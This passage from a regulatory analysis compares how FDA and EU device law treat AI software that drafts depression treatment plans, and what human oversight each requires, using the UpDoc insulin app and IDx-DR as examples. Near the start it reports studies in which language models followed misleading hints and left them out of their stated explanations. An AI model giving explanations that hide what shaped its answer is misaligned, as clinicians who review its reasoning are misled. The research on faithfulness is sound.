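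In another test, the models received a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and they chose that answer in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time. A passing remark in a therapist's notes, such as "possible bipolar?", might similarly shape a treatment plan without appearing in the stated reasons.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar experiment on six models, most of them open, with 150 MedQA questions. The models named the clinical concepts behind each answer, and the researchers removed those concepts from the question one by one. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. The figure was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%).

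Removal tests like these probably understate how faithful the explanations are. If a question contains several clues to the same diagnosis, removing one may not change the answer, even if the model used them all. That may also be why the score was lower for correct answers, since easy questions tend to contain more clues. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because different methods make different assumptions and can disagree. The hint experiment is harder to dismiss, because the researchers knew what had influenced the answer and could see that the explanation left it out.

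*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model can be correct and complete even when its stated reasoning did not cause its answer. So if a plan is correct and its explanation is sensible, a therapist can assess the explanation as an argument but still cannot treat it as a record of what the software did.

### Variation and undisclosed training data

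Explanations also change from one run to the next. When Bolla and colleagues asked the models each question ten times, the average model gave the same answer in 73% to 96% of runs. But of all the concepts cited in any two explanations for the same question, only about 3% to 14% appeared in both.

The evidence on written advice is more mixed. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that small models almost always reworded their answers, although the meaning stayed similar. *Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), a closer parallel to version B, found that the same patient profile could lead to prescriptions with different structures. The intensity of resistance exercise was the least stable part. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), physicians' ratings of preventive measures varied more than the models' ratings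 did.

A therapist can review the draft on the screen even if the software might produce a different one for the same patient next time. But the validation results are less informative about that one draft, because they describe performance over many. The maker should at least test repeated drafts for the same patient and report how often the recommended treatment changes.

Training data are a harder problem. If version B runs on another firm's language model, the company may be unable to tell therapists whether the training data represent their patients, which resembles one of the gaps in the mammogram example. The company could argue that the relevant data are the guidelines and notes it gives the model, and could publish a validation study of the finished product. That argument is plausible if the model only puts guideline recommendations into readable prose, but if the model chooses between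 therapies, its training probably influences the choice.

### Can version B pass?

Criterion 4 is meant to keep clinicians from relying primarily on the software, which supports reading "basis" as evidence. A therapist who can check a plan against a guideline and the patient's history can avoid that reliance without knowing how the software produced the plan. People assess a colleague's advice in much the same way. But the FDA also asks for information about the process, including how the software applied its logic and, in the mammogram example, which variables mattered most.

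Citations alone show the evidence for the plan the model drafted, not for the options it left out. A therapist may find good support for cognitive behavioural therapy in the draft and never learn that the same guideline recommends another treatment for the patient.

Version B is most likely to escape FDA review if the company builds it like the kidney tool. Fixed rules would match the patient to a guideline and list every option the guideline recommends. The language model would turn the therapist's choice into a plan, with quotations that a program has checked. If the model instead picks the treatment and then explains the choice, version B probably fails under the current guidance. The company would have to persuade the FDA that its alternative approach still lets therapists review the basis for the recommendation.

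### Enabling a review and carrying one out

A therapist can still approve a well-documented plan without reading it. The wording of criterion 4 does not prevent this, because it covers what the software's maker intends and enables, not what clinicians do. Defenders of that approach can argue that a product rule should go no further, since a textbook does not become a medical device because doctors skim it, and licensing boards and courts can deal with careless professionals.

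The features that let clinicians review a recommendation can also discourage them from doing so. In 48 decisions studied by Chanda and colleagues, physicians started with the right answer and an AI assistant then gave a wrong one. The physicians kept their answer 92% of the time when no citation seemed to support the assistant, but only 34.8% of the time when one did. A maker that saw such results in its own tests could hardly claim that showing sources is enough to stop clinicians from relying primarily on the software.

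The FDA has some room to act on this without a change in the statute. It considers the level of automation under criterion 4, and it can infer a maker's intent from design and advertising. The federal rule that protects makers who merely know of unintended uses may not cover software that the FDA has not reviewed. If version B had a button that approved the whole plan at once, and the company advertised "a finished plan in ten seconds", the FDA could treat both as evidence that the company never intended therapists to review the plan.

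## What supervision does the FDA require once the software is a device?

US device law has no general rule requiring a clinician to check each recommendation before a patient acts on it. The FDA decides how much supervision each device needs and can set conditions in several parts of an authorisation. This applies to version B, the drafted plan, if it does not qualify for the exclusion and gets no enforcement discretion.

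- **Indications for use.** These name the condition, the patients and the users. They can also state what a clinician must set up before the software acts.
- **Prescription-only status.** A licensed practitioner has to order the device, but need not read everything it later produces.
- **Labelling.** This carries the instructions, the warnings and sometimes the test results.
- **Special controls.** Later products of the same type must meet them too.
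- **Human-factors testing.** The company has typical users carry out the tasks that matter for safety, to see whether they make dangerous mistakes.
- **Limits on changes.** These determine which modifications the company can make without going back to the FDA.

For generative AI, FDA staff wrote in 2024 that reviewers also need to know how autonomous the device is, and whether and how it keeps a human involved.

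### A diabetes app that talks to patients

The clearest public example that uses a language model is UpDoc, an insulin app from a Californian company of the same name. The FDA cleared it in December 2025 (K253281). The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists its intended use as medication management for adults with type 2 diabetes. Patients report their blood glucose, and the app tells them how much insulin to take. It is available only on prescription.

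The clinician sets the treatment plan in a web portal. The plan includes the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the algorithm for adjusting the dose. It also covers how the app should respond to non-emergency high or low blood sugar and related symptoms.

A fixed protocol then calculates each dose from those settings and the patient's data. According to the clearance letter, which the FDA (2025) published with a summary written by the company, a single adjustment cannot exceed 20% in either direction unless the clinician decides otherwise. The clinician also sets how often the dose can rise, which may be every 3 to 10 days depending on the insulin.

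The patient can type or speak to a conversational agent to report glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, and to receive new instructions.

The clinician therefore approves the rules in advance, and the app can change the dose without further approval. But repeated dose reductions trigger a review by the clinician. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. If the plan covers the symptom, the app may change the dose or lock, depending on what the clinician specified.

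Neither FDA document mentions a language model, but the company's June 2026 launch announcement calls the product the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models" (UpDoc, 2026). *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, explains that the language model handles the conversation while a locked algorithm sets the dose. The FDA's record supports the point about the algorithm, because it requires the dosing logic to remain deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

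Steptoe treats the announcement as referring to this clearance. Innolitics, a device consultancy, was less sure in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) whether it referred to this clearance or a newer one.

In this design the language model is unlikely to invent a dose, but it could pass on the wrong facts, which Innolitics considers the main risk. If a patient says, "It was 140, no, 114," and the agent records 140, the protocol would correctly calculate a dose from the wrong number. If the patient mentions feeling shaky and the agent does not record it as a symptom, the lock may never engage.

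### The evidence for UpDoc

According to UpDoc's summary, "No clinical testing was performed" for the submission. The company supplied software tests, cybersecurity tests and human-factors studies. Participants in the human-factors studies were clinicians who manage diabetes and adult patients whose experience with technology and with managing the disease varied. The FDA concluded that users could operate the app without errors that would compromise safety or treatment. The published documents give no error rate for the agent's handling of what patients say to it, which is the figure one would most want for a language model in this role.

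The company did not need a clinical study because it had a predicate, Hygieia's d-Nav. Like UpDoc, d-Nav calculates the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes from a plan that a clinician sets up. Patients enter data into d-Nav on a keypad, and UpDoc added voice, chat and the symptom checks.

UpDoc says in its announcement that the platform follows a clinical trial its founders led at Stanford. According to Innolitics, that trial studied a voice-based system for managing insulin and ended in December 2022, more than a year before the company publicly described its use of language models. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the current conversational agent.

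UpDoc's use of the 510(k) route is a little surprising, because in 2024 FDA staff doubted that generative AI devices could rely on older non-generative predicates. The published documents on UpDoc contain no discussion of this issue. The route was probably available because the language model does not calculate the dose, so the part that could do the most direct harm works much like d-Nav.

Both products fall under a class II regulation that was written for lung-function calculators and that the FDA also uses for drug-dose calculators. Innolitics points out that this regulation has no detailed list of special controls. Most of the supervision specific to UpDoc therefore comes from its indications and design.

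### Changes approved in advance

A company normally needs a new 510(k) for a major change to a device's intended use, or for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the device statute lets the company submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future modifications and how it will test them. If the FDA clears the plan, the company can make those modifications without another 510(k).

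UpDoc's plan covers five kinds of change:

- **Default settings and clinical definitions**, including the maximum dose a clinician can configure and the symptoms that count as signs of low blood sugar.
- **Insulin products**, such as newly approved versions.
- **Dosing features**, such as adjusting a dose for the carbohydrates in a meal.
- **The interface**, including Spanish and Mandarin versions.
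- **Ways of entering data**, such as a connection to another glucose monitor.

Before UpDoc releases a change, the change must pass every automated test and experts must review it. Imported data must match manually entered values exactly, and the dosing logic must stay deterministic. The company then informs clinicians and patients through the portal, the app and updated instructions. The FDA's description of the plan includes no step in which the prescribing clinician agrees to the update.

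Some of these changes may matter more than they sound. A new definition of low-blood-sugar symptoms could change when the app locks. Adding a language counts as an interface change, but a conversational agent that records symptoms reliably in English may do so less reliably in Mandarin. The plan provides for human-factors evaluation according to risk, which might catch the problem, but the published tests do not specifically measure the accuracy of conversations in each language.

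The plan does not list replacing the language model as a permitted change. UpDoc would have to assess whether a replacement could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and submit a new 510(k) if it could. The FDA warns that failing to submit a required 510(k) would make the device adulterated and misbranded, in violation of the statute. Quality rules require the company to review, approve and document even minor changes.

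All of this assumes that the company makes changes in separate, testable releases. As of November 2024, the FDA had not authorised any "unlocked" AI device, meaning one whose model keeps learning during use.

### Screening for eye disease without a clinician's reading

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, AI software that screens adults with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. The agency described it as the first authorised AI diagnostic system to give a screening decision without a clinician having to interpret the image, according to Muoio's *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy*.

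Staff in a primary care office photograph the patient's retinas and upload the images. The software either detects more than mild retinopathy and refers the patient to an eye specialist, or gives a negative result and recommends another screening in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

In a trial of more than 900 adults with diabetes, the software missed about one in eight patients who had more than mild retinopathy (87.3% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged about one in ten of those who did not (89.5% specificity). The trial took place in primary care offices, according to the University of Iowa's *FDA’s first clearance of AI for autonomous detection of diabetic retinopathy* (2018). Its results are therefore more relevant to ordinary use than those of a test on stored images would be.

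IDx-DR had no suitable predicate, so it went through De Novo. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* created a new type of class II device, retinal diagnostic software. The special controls for this type, which appear in the eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, the online edition of the federal regulations, replace the clinician's reading of each image with requirements for the product and the people who operate it:

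- The company must provide clinical data on accuracy under the expected conditions of use, with confidence intervals. The data must also show how much the results vary with the operator and the camera.
- It must supply a training programme on taking good images, and test how the training affects users' performance.
- It must have a protocol that describes how large a technical change would have to be to significantly affect safety or effectiveness.
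- The labelling must summarise the clinical results and warn against using the software to screen for other diseases. It must also warn that the result is only a screening diagnosis and that patients need to be told to get follow-up care.

After the software decides, a specialist still examines the patients it refers, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit but not necessarily to treatment. A missed case is more serious, because the patient's next planned check may be a year away. The FDA had evidence of how often this happens when it accepted the risk.

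The FDA required clinical accuracy data for IDx-DR, where the software makes the judgement, but not for UpDoc, where a clinician sets the rules for each patient. This may mean that the FDA requires more evidence when clinicians have less control, but two cases do not establish a policy. The regulatory route also explains part of the difference, since UpDoc had a predicate and IDx-DR did not. However, FDA staff similarly expected in the 2024 paper that generative devices would need new kinds of evidence if they introduced more automation or treated patients with little or no professional oversight.

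### Other language-model devices

It is hard to check whether UpDoc was the first, or how many similar devices have followed. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices in September 2026, none of them for generative AI in mental health. The count is of little use for other fields. The FDA's published documents on UpDoc do not mention a language model, so a search of such documents could miss other devices that contain one.

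Software can adjust doses automatically without a language model. In September 2026 the FDA cleared MODI, a prescription app from the Israeli company DreaMed Diabetes that is not known to use one. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli startup develops injection-based diabetes app, receives FDA clearance* describes the app as automatically optimising insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. Pennic (2026), in *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI*, reports that the adjustments go directly to patients.

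Some companies may be able to postpone part of the premarket process. In July 2026 the FDA announced the first participant in TEMPO, a pilot programme for digital health devices (FDA, 2026). Reuter (2026), in *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*, reports that selected devices are exempt from certain premarket requirements while their makers collect data from real-world use through Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. In a blog post, *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices*, Yesil Science (2026) names four participants and says critics object that the companies largely define their own safety limits. If that is right, the terms of the pilot matter more for those products than the conditions in an ordinary authorisation. The FDA has not settled its general approach to generative AI devices, and in August 2026 it asked for public comment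 on how to regulate them (FDA, 2026).

### Version B as a device

Version B appears to have more human supervision than UpDoc or IDx-DR because a therapist approves every plan. But UpDoc enforces the clinician's limits automatically, while version B depends on the therapist noticing any problems in a draft.

The company could borrow from UpDoc's design. The therapist would choose the type of therapy and set limits, such as the number of sessions and any techniques to avoid. Fixed rules would keep the plan within those limits, and stop the draft and alert the therapist if a questionnaire indicated suicidal thoughts. The language model would only put the therapist's choices into words. This would make the software easier to test. The company would probably still need a De Novo request if there were no suitable predicate, and the FDA could attach special controls.

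If the model chooses the treatment itself, it is hard to produce the kind of evidence that supported IDx-DR. A trial can count how many cases of retinopathy the software misses, but two competent therapists may write different plans for the same patient, and both plans may be good. The company could compare patients' outcomes under software-drafted and therapist-written plans, but that would take much longer. The FDA would probably rely heavily on the therapist's approval instead, and the indications for use might require a therapist to review and finalise each plan.

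In that case the human-factors study would need to test the therapists' review. Rejecting a bad plan is the most important task for safety, so the company should include drafts with deliberate errors. One draft might leave out a recent suicide attempt that appears in the therapist's notes. Showing only that therapists can open, edit and approve a plan would provide little evidence that their supervision protects patients.

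Updates to version B would be harder to manage than UpDoc's because version B would have no deterministic calculation to hold constant. A change control plan could require the company to run a fixed set of patient cases several times each after every update and have clinicians judge the resulting plans. The company would also need its supplier to keep the current language model available until those tests were finished. In 2024, the FDA suggested two further special controls for generative devices: monitoring safety and performance after sale, and notification when a device is not performing as intended.

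## How does the EU classify software that proposes treatment?

In the EU, software that recommends a treatment for a particular patient is a medical device even if a clinician can check every recommendation. EU law has no equivalent of the four US criteria, and the clinician's role in the decision can at most affect the software's risk class. Version A of the depression tool, the psychiatrist's ranked list, can therefore be sold in the United States without FDA review if its explanations are good enough, but in Europe a notified body would have to assess it first.

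The company first establishes whether its software has a medical purpose, a step lawyers call qualification, and then applies the classification rules in an annex to the MDR.

### The Snitem ruling

The leading case on qualification began with a 2014 French decree that required national certification for software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. Snitem, a trade association for device companies, and Philips France asked France's highest administrative court to annul it. They argued that at least some of this software was a medical device and carried the CE mark, which shows that a device meets EU requirements, so France could not demand a second approval. The French court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether prescribing software is a device even though it does not itself act on the body. Minssen, Mimler and Mak describe the ruling as the Court's first on stand-alone software as a medical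 device.

In *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), the Court of Justice held that whether software is a medical device depends on its purpose. Software qualifies if it compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering and looks for contraindications, interactions or excessive doses. It can act on the body directly or through the doctor who writes the prescription.

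In the Court's view, software is not a device if it only stores or transmits patient data, names the generic version of a drug, or displays the contraindications listed in the manufacturer's instructions. A doctor who reads those instructions on a screen still has to compare them with the patient's history, whereas the software in the French case did the comparison.

The ruling also prevents member states from requiring further certification of a prescribing function that already has its CE mark, so the product can circulate throughout the EU. Only the medical modules of a larger program need the mark. In version B, the module that drafts a treatment plan would need it, but a separate module for invoices would not.

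The case arose under a 1993 directive that the MDR has replaced. The Court's reasoning still applies because the MDR keeps the purposes the Court relied on and adds prediction and prognosis. Under that reasoning, a drug-interaction alert is a device in the EU, even though it can fall outside US device law.

### Five questions about qualification

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) sets out the official method in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019). The group consists of representatives of the member states, and the Commission chairs it. Its guidance is not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of EU law. The group revised the document in June 2025. Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, found that the revision made useful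 clarifications but no substantive changes.

The guidance sets out five questions:

1. Is the product software, meaning instructions that process input data and create output data?
2. Is it an accessory to a device, or does it drive or influence a piece of medical hardware? If so, device law covers it on that ground.
3. Does it do more than store, archive, transmit, losslessly compress or simply search data?
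4. Does it act for the benefit of individual patients?
5. Does it have a medical purpose of its own under the legal definition?

A searchable library of depression guidelines would fail the third question, and a program that displays the same treatment pathway for everyone would fail the fourth. Version A passes both because it uses a patient's record to rank treatments for that patient. The MDCG lists decision-support software as a category of device and describes it as combining general medical information with patient-specific data to recommend a diagnosis or treatment.

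None of the questions is about how likely the software is to harm anyone or whether a clinician can see the basis for its output. The kidney-disease tool that passes the FDA's test would be a device in the EU for the same reason as version A.

Version C, the therapy chatbot, also qualifies. In a May 2025 draft of the revision, the MDCG added several examples of digital therapy. One is software that tracks a patient's depression with questionnaires and selects exercises and videos to reduce the symptoms. Another gives people with schizophrenia personalised interventions based on their answers to daily surveys. It is less clear whether Version D qualifies, because its maker claims only that it supports people under stress.

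### Rule 11

Before the MDR, qualification cost a software company fairly little. Bristows' *A forensic dissection of revised classification Rule 11*, an analysis by a law firm, explains that the 1993 directive had no rule written for software, so most stand-alone programs fell into class I. The makers certified these products themselves, even if errors could seriously affect patients' health. Rule 11 of the MDR was the EU's answer, and it has three parts:

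- **Decisions about care.** Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
- **Monitoring.** Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa. It is in class IIb if it monitors vital parameters and a change in them could put the patient in immediate danger.
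- **Everything else.** All other software is in class I.

The MDCG considers the first part applicable to medical software in general, which leaves very little software for the last part. Its examples of class I software are an app that calculates fertile days for people trying to conceive and an app that turns symbols into speech for people with a communication disorder. Almost every other maker of medical software now needs a notified body. Bristows reports that the change overloaded these bodies with products they had seldom assessed before.

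Taken literally, the rule could put treatment software much higher than class IIa. Depression can end in suicide, so a poor choice of treatment "may cause" death, and even a ranked list for a psychiatrist would belong in class III with the riskiest implants. Bristows reads the rule this way and objects that it classifies software by the severity of a harm, regardless of its probability. The MDCG reads it less strictly, asking whether decisions based on incorrect information from the software are "reasonably likely" to have such an impact, and offers companies a grid to help them decide.

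### The international risk grid

The grid comes from a 2014 framework by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of authorities from around the world. It combines the patient's situation with the significance of the software's output. The MDCG matches each combination to an EU class:

| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
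|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from the trade association for medical imaging and health IT, reproduces the forum's definitions. Software drives clinical management if clinicians use its output to guide the next test or treatment, for example as an aid to diagnosis. It informs clinical management if it sets out options or gathers relevant information without triggering immediate or near-term action. The FDA dropped this distinction in 2022.

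The line between informing and driving management is unclear. COCIR points out that software often gives a single conclusion instead of several options, so a strict regulator could hold that most of it drives management. For depression, this distinction does not change the class. The MDCG treats depression as a serious situation, in which software that informs or drives management is class IIa. The class rises to IIb when the software treats the patient.

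One of the MDCG's examples is software that ranks chemotherapy options for a clinician, based on the patient's history, characteristics and imaging results. Cancer is a critical situation, but the list only informs the clinician, so the software is in class IIa and needs assessment by a notified body. In the United States, the FDA gives a similar chemotherapy example of software that is not a device.

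### Therapy software and Rule 22

Rules other than Rule 11 can also apply to a therapy product. Rule 22, for example, places active therapeutic devices in class III if they have a built-in diagnostic function that "significantly determines" how the device manages the patient. The rule's examples include closed-loop systems, which measure something about the patient and adjust the treatment accordingly, and automated external defibrillators, which analyze the heart's rhythm to determine whether to give a shock. If several rules fit a product, the strictest one applies.

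Under Rule 22, the MDCG places cognitive therapy software in class III if the software uses its own diagnostic findings to adapt the treatment, for example of depression. If a specialist instead determines the necessary therapy from the software's output, the software is in class IIa under Rule 11, because it drives clinical management in a serious situation.

A specialist's involvement therefore appears to lower the class by two steps. But the specialist in that example chooses the therapy. A therapist who only watches while a chatbot adapts its own treatment does not break the loop between diagnosis and treatment. The example therefore gives a company little support for claiming class IIa because of such supervision.

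Another of the group's examples makes the classification uncertain even when the software's output goes to a specialist. Software that scores depression from a patient's symptoms is in class IIb, because it diagnoses in a serious situation. If cognitive therapy software produces such a score for a specialist, one example points to class IIa and the other to class IIb. The strictest-rule principle favours IIb. The company could avoid the problem by having the clinician make the diagnosis and using the software only to suggest what to do next.

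### Versions A, B and C

**Version A** is most likely in class IIa, because it resembles the chemotherapy list and depression is in a lower row of the grid than cancer. Showing only one treatment, which matters greatly in the United States, might count as driving management instead of informing it, but the class would stay the same. If the company marketed the list for patients in immediate danger of suicide, a regulator could call that situation critical, and software that drove its management would be in class IIb. Reading "may cause" death literally would put the software in class III, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the MDCG's examples.

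**Version B** is probably also in class IIa. The drafted plan guides the next treatment, and the therapist makes the final choice, much like the specialist in the cognitive therapy example. Rule 22 is unlikely to apply because the software does not deliver the therapy. Two things could move it to class IIb. If it calculated questionnaire scores itself to diagnose the patient, rather than receiving them as input, it would match the depression-scoring example. A notified body might also conclude that the software in effect selects the treatment, because it writes a complete plan that the therapist can approve with one button. The guidance has no test for distinguishing a therapist who determines the therapy from one who only signs off on it.

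The stakes are lower than in the United States, because version B needs a notified body's assessment either way.

The answers diverge most for **Version C**. A chatbot that gives the patient a weekly mood questionnaire and changes its exercises when the score worsens closely matches the MDCG's example for class III. The company could reply that a clinician diagnosed the patient before treatment began and that the chatbot merely holds a conversation. That argument is stronger for a chatbot without a questionnaire, but a language model adapts each reply to what the patient has written, so it may infer that the patient is getting worse and change its approach without producing a score. A regulator would have to decide whether such an inference is a diagnostic function, and how to find it in software that keeps no separate record of it.

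Whether Rule 22 covers therapy by conversation at all is also debatable. The MDR defines an active therapeutic device as one that supports, modifies, replaces or restores biological functions or structures in order to treat an illness or disability. A defibrillator plainly does this, but whether a chatbot does depends on how one describes the effects of psychotherapy. The MDCG assumes in its example that therapy software fits the definition, but courts don't have to follow it.

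Without Rule 22, version C would fall under Rule 11, and the grid suggests class IIb because the output treats a patient in a serious situation. Some companies may hope for a lower class, since most patient self-management apps have ended up in class IIa, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), a law-firm commentary. Class IIa might suit an app that helps patients follow their therapist's plan, but it is a poor fit for a product that its maker sells as the treatment itself.

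Moving from class IIb to class III would be expensive. According to COCIR, class III devices require a clinical investigation, with some exceptions, and the class also affects how often a notified body samples the technical documentation. When COCIR published its paper in April 2026, the EU's device database contained only three class III software products, all for programming implanted nerve stimulators. None was therapy software, six years after the MDCG first published its example. This is weak evidence that notified bodies reject the example, since companies did not yet have to register their devices in the database and may have avoided building the feature that leads to class III.

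That last possibility should trouble regulators, because the company could argue for a lower class by removing the weekly questionnaire from version C, which would make the chatbot worse at noticing when a patient is deteriorating. The company could instead keep the questionnaire and send the results to a therapist who decides on any change. That design is closer to what the MDCG's example rewards, but the company would need to employ or recruit the therapists.

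### The Commission's proposed Rule 11

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission set out wide-ranging changes to the MDR and the regulation on diagnostic tests in *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro*. According to RAPS, a Commission official said the proposed change to Rule 11 should match the class of software more closely to clinical risk and avoid pushing products into higher classes.

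The new rule would start from class I. It would apply to software whose output "confers a clinical benefit" and serves a purpose such as diagnosis, treatment, monitoring or prediction. The exceptions are as follows:

- **Class III:** the output is for a critical situation, with a risk of causing death or an irreversible deterioration in health.
- **Class IIb:** the output is for a serious situation, with a risk of causing a serious deterioration or a surgical intervention, or it drives clinical management in a critical situation.
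- **Class IIa:** the output is for a non-serious situation, or it drives clinical management in a serious situation, or it informs clinical management in a critical or serious one.

Every situation is critical, serious or non-serious, so it is hard to think of software that would remain in class I under this wording. The law firm Bristows compared the proposal with the grid and concluded that all the categories would keep their present class. Another firm, Gleiss Lutz, warns in *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* that software could be placed in class IIa simply because people use it in non-serious situations. According to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, the amendment largely confirms class IIa as the minimum for almost all medical software.

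Baker McKenzie reads the proposal more generously. It expects that products such as patient self-management apps could move down to class I and not need a notified body, although it thinks the text leaves too much room for interpretation. This reading fits the Commission's stated aim and the opening words of the rule, but it does not explain the reference to non-serious situations, which would have no function if such software could stay in class I. The critics' reading fits the text better, and the legislature could settle the dispute by deleting a few words.

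The proposal might help more by replacing decisions that "may cause" harm with situations that carry "a risk of causing" it. Bristows notes that risk normally includes probability as well as severity, which would weaken the literal argument for putting version A in class III. The firm is not sure this would change any outcomes, since even a very unlikely event carries some risk. COCIR adds that the text does not make clear whether the risk must come from the software's output, the disease or the surrounding situation. If it is the disease, a low-risk tool for depression could still end up in a higher class.

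The present rule refers to information used to make decisions, so for version C, a company might argue that a chatbot delivering therapy provides no such information. The proposed rule would remove that argument because it refers to any output used for treatment, which directly covers the chatbot's replies.

### Professional oversight as a test of risk

COCIR supports revising Rule 11 but opposes the Commission's wording. It mainly objects to the distinction between driving and informing clinical management. A maker writes its own statement of intended purpose, so two companies with nearly identical software could obtain different classes by wording that statement differently. The association would replace the distinction with a question about oversight by a health care professional.

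Under COCIR's main proposal, software for non-serious situations would be in class I. Software for serious or critical situations would be in class IIa if a professional oversees it. Without oversight, it would be in class IIb for serious situations and class III for critical ones. The professional could accept or reject each output, as a doctor might approve every dose, or monitor the software's safety and performance over time, for instance on a dashboard. COCIR says the oversight must be "real and effective", and that authorities could check this by asking whether someone reviews the output before anyone acts on it and can override it.

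The table assumes that depression is a serious situation and that version C has no professional oversight unless stated.

| Version | Current guidance | Commission's proposal | COCIR's main proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ranked list | IIa | IIa | IIa |
| B: drafted plan | IIa | IIa | IIa |
| C under Rule 11 | IIb | IIb | IIb, or IIa with oversight |
| C if Rule 22 applies | III | III | III |

COCIR's criterion is attractive because a clinician who catches errors reduces the risk to patients, and the present Rule 11 doesn't mention clinicians. But a company can write "for use under the supervision of a therapist" as easily as "informs clinical management". The proposal would also treat a therapist who checks a dashboard the same as one who reviews each output. Version C could drop to class IIa under Rule 11 because a therapist looks at weekly averages for fifty patients, even if the therapist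 reads none of the conversations in which something might go wrong.

COCIR also offers a second version of the rule without class III. It argues that software usually harms people indirectly, and that a compulsory clinical investigation is often unsuitable for diagnostic software because retrospective data may provide stronger evidence. This argument works for software that reads scans, since researchers can compare its answers with confirmed diagnoses, but it is less convincing for a therapy chatbot, whose effect on patients can be seen only when they use it. COCIR partly allows for this by relying on Rule 22 to keep therapy software with a diagnostic function in class III for critical mental illnesses.

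### Where the reform stands

EANM (2026), the European association for nuclear medicine, welcomed the wider reform and asked legislators to remove barriers to software innovation. The trade association MedTech Europe sees the reform as the industry's main remaining opportunity after Parliament and the Council decided in May 2026 to keep medical devices under the EU AI Act. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a June progress report that does not mention Rule 11, records that national delegations generally welcomed the proposal, but that several were cautious about the combined effect of so many simplifications.

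Parliament and the Council must both agree before the proposal becomes law (European Parliament, 2025). In June the Council had not yet reached a common position, and Parliament expected to vote in early 2027. That vote seems to have been moved up, as Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that it would take place in December. Parliament's public health committee has now adopted its position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The committee's text largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Even if the full Parliament supports the text, it would still have to negotiate with the Council. As of December 2026, companies still have to classify their software under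 the existing Rule 11.

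## What human oversight does EU law require?

The MDR requires the company to make version B safe for its intended users, whether or not a clinician reviews the output. It does not require a therapist to check each plan the software drafts. The EU AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems in general, adds explicit rules on human oversight. These rules will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, and a pending reform could prevent most of them from ever applying directly.

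### What the MDR requires of the maker

Under Annex I of the MDR, a maker must deal with risks in a set order. It must first remove or reduce them through safe design, then add protective measures, such as alarms, against the risks it cannot remove, and finally warn users about any that remain and train them if necessary. Suppose version B sometimes leaves a patient's recent suicide attempt out of a draft. A line in the manual telling therapists to look for omissions would not be enough if the company could have the software search the notes for such events and show them beside the plan.

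The maker must also reduce the risk of errors in use, taking account of users' knowledge, training and work setting. If therapists will approve plans in the ten minutes between appointments, the company has to design for that. Devices for lay people, which would include version C, must work with the skills lay people have, and the maker must reduce the risk that users misinterpret the results.

The instructions must state the intended users and patients, the remaining risks and any special training users need. After sale, the maker must keep collecting data on how the device performs and report serious incidents to the authorities. For a class IIa device such as version B, the maker must also update a safety report at least every two years. The MDR's definition of an incident includes errors caused by a device's ergonomics and inadequate information from the maker. So if a therapist approves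 a harmful plan because the screen hid a warning, the maker can't dismiss this as the therapist's mistake.

None of these provisions requires a clinician to approve each decision. Rule 22 provides for closed-loop devices, which adjust treatment without anyone's approval. A company may choose clinician review as a safety measure, and a notified body may conclude, based on the product's risks, that version B is acceptably safe only with such a review.

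### How a medical device becomes a high-risk AI system

The AI Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk AI systems". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as the EU changed it in July 2026. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions:

1. It is a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I, which include the MDR, or a safety component of such a product.
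2. That product needs an assessment by an independent body before sale.

Version B meets both conditions because it is itself a medical device, and even class IIa devices require assessment by a notified body. Version C also meets both. Version A might not be an AI system if it only applies rules that people wrote from a guideline, since the Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. If an algorithm learned the ranking from patient records, version A would be a high-risk AI system.

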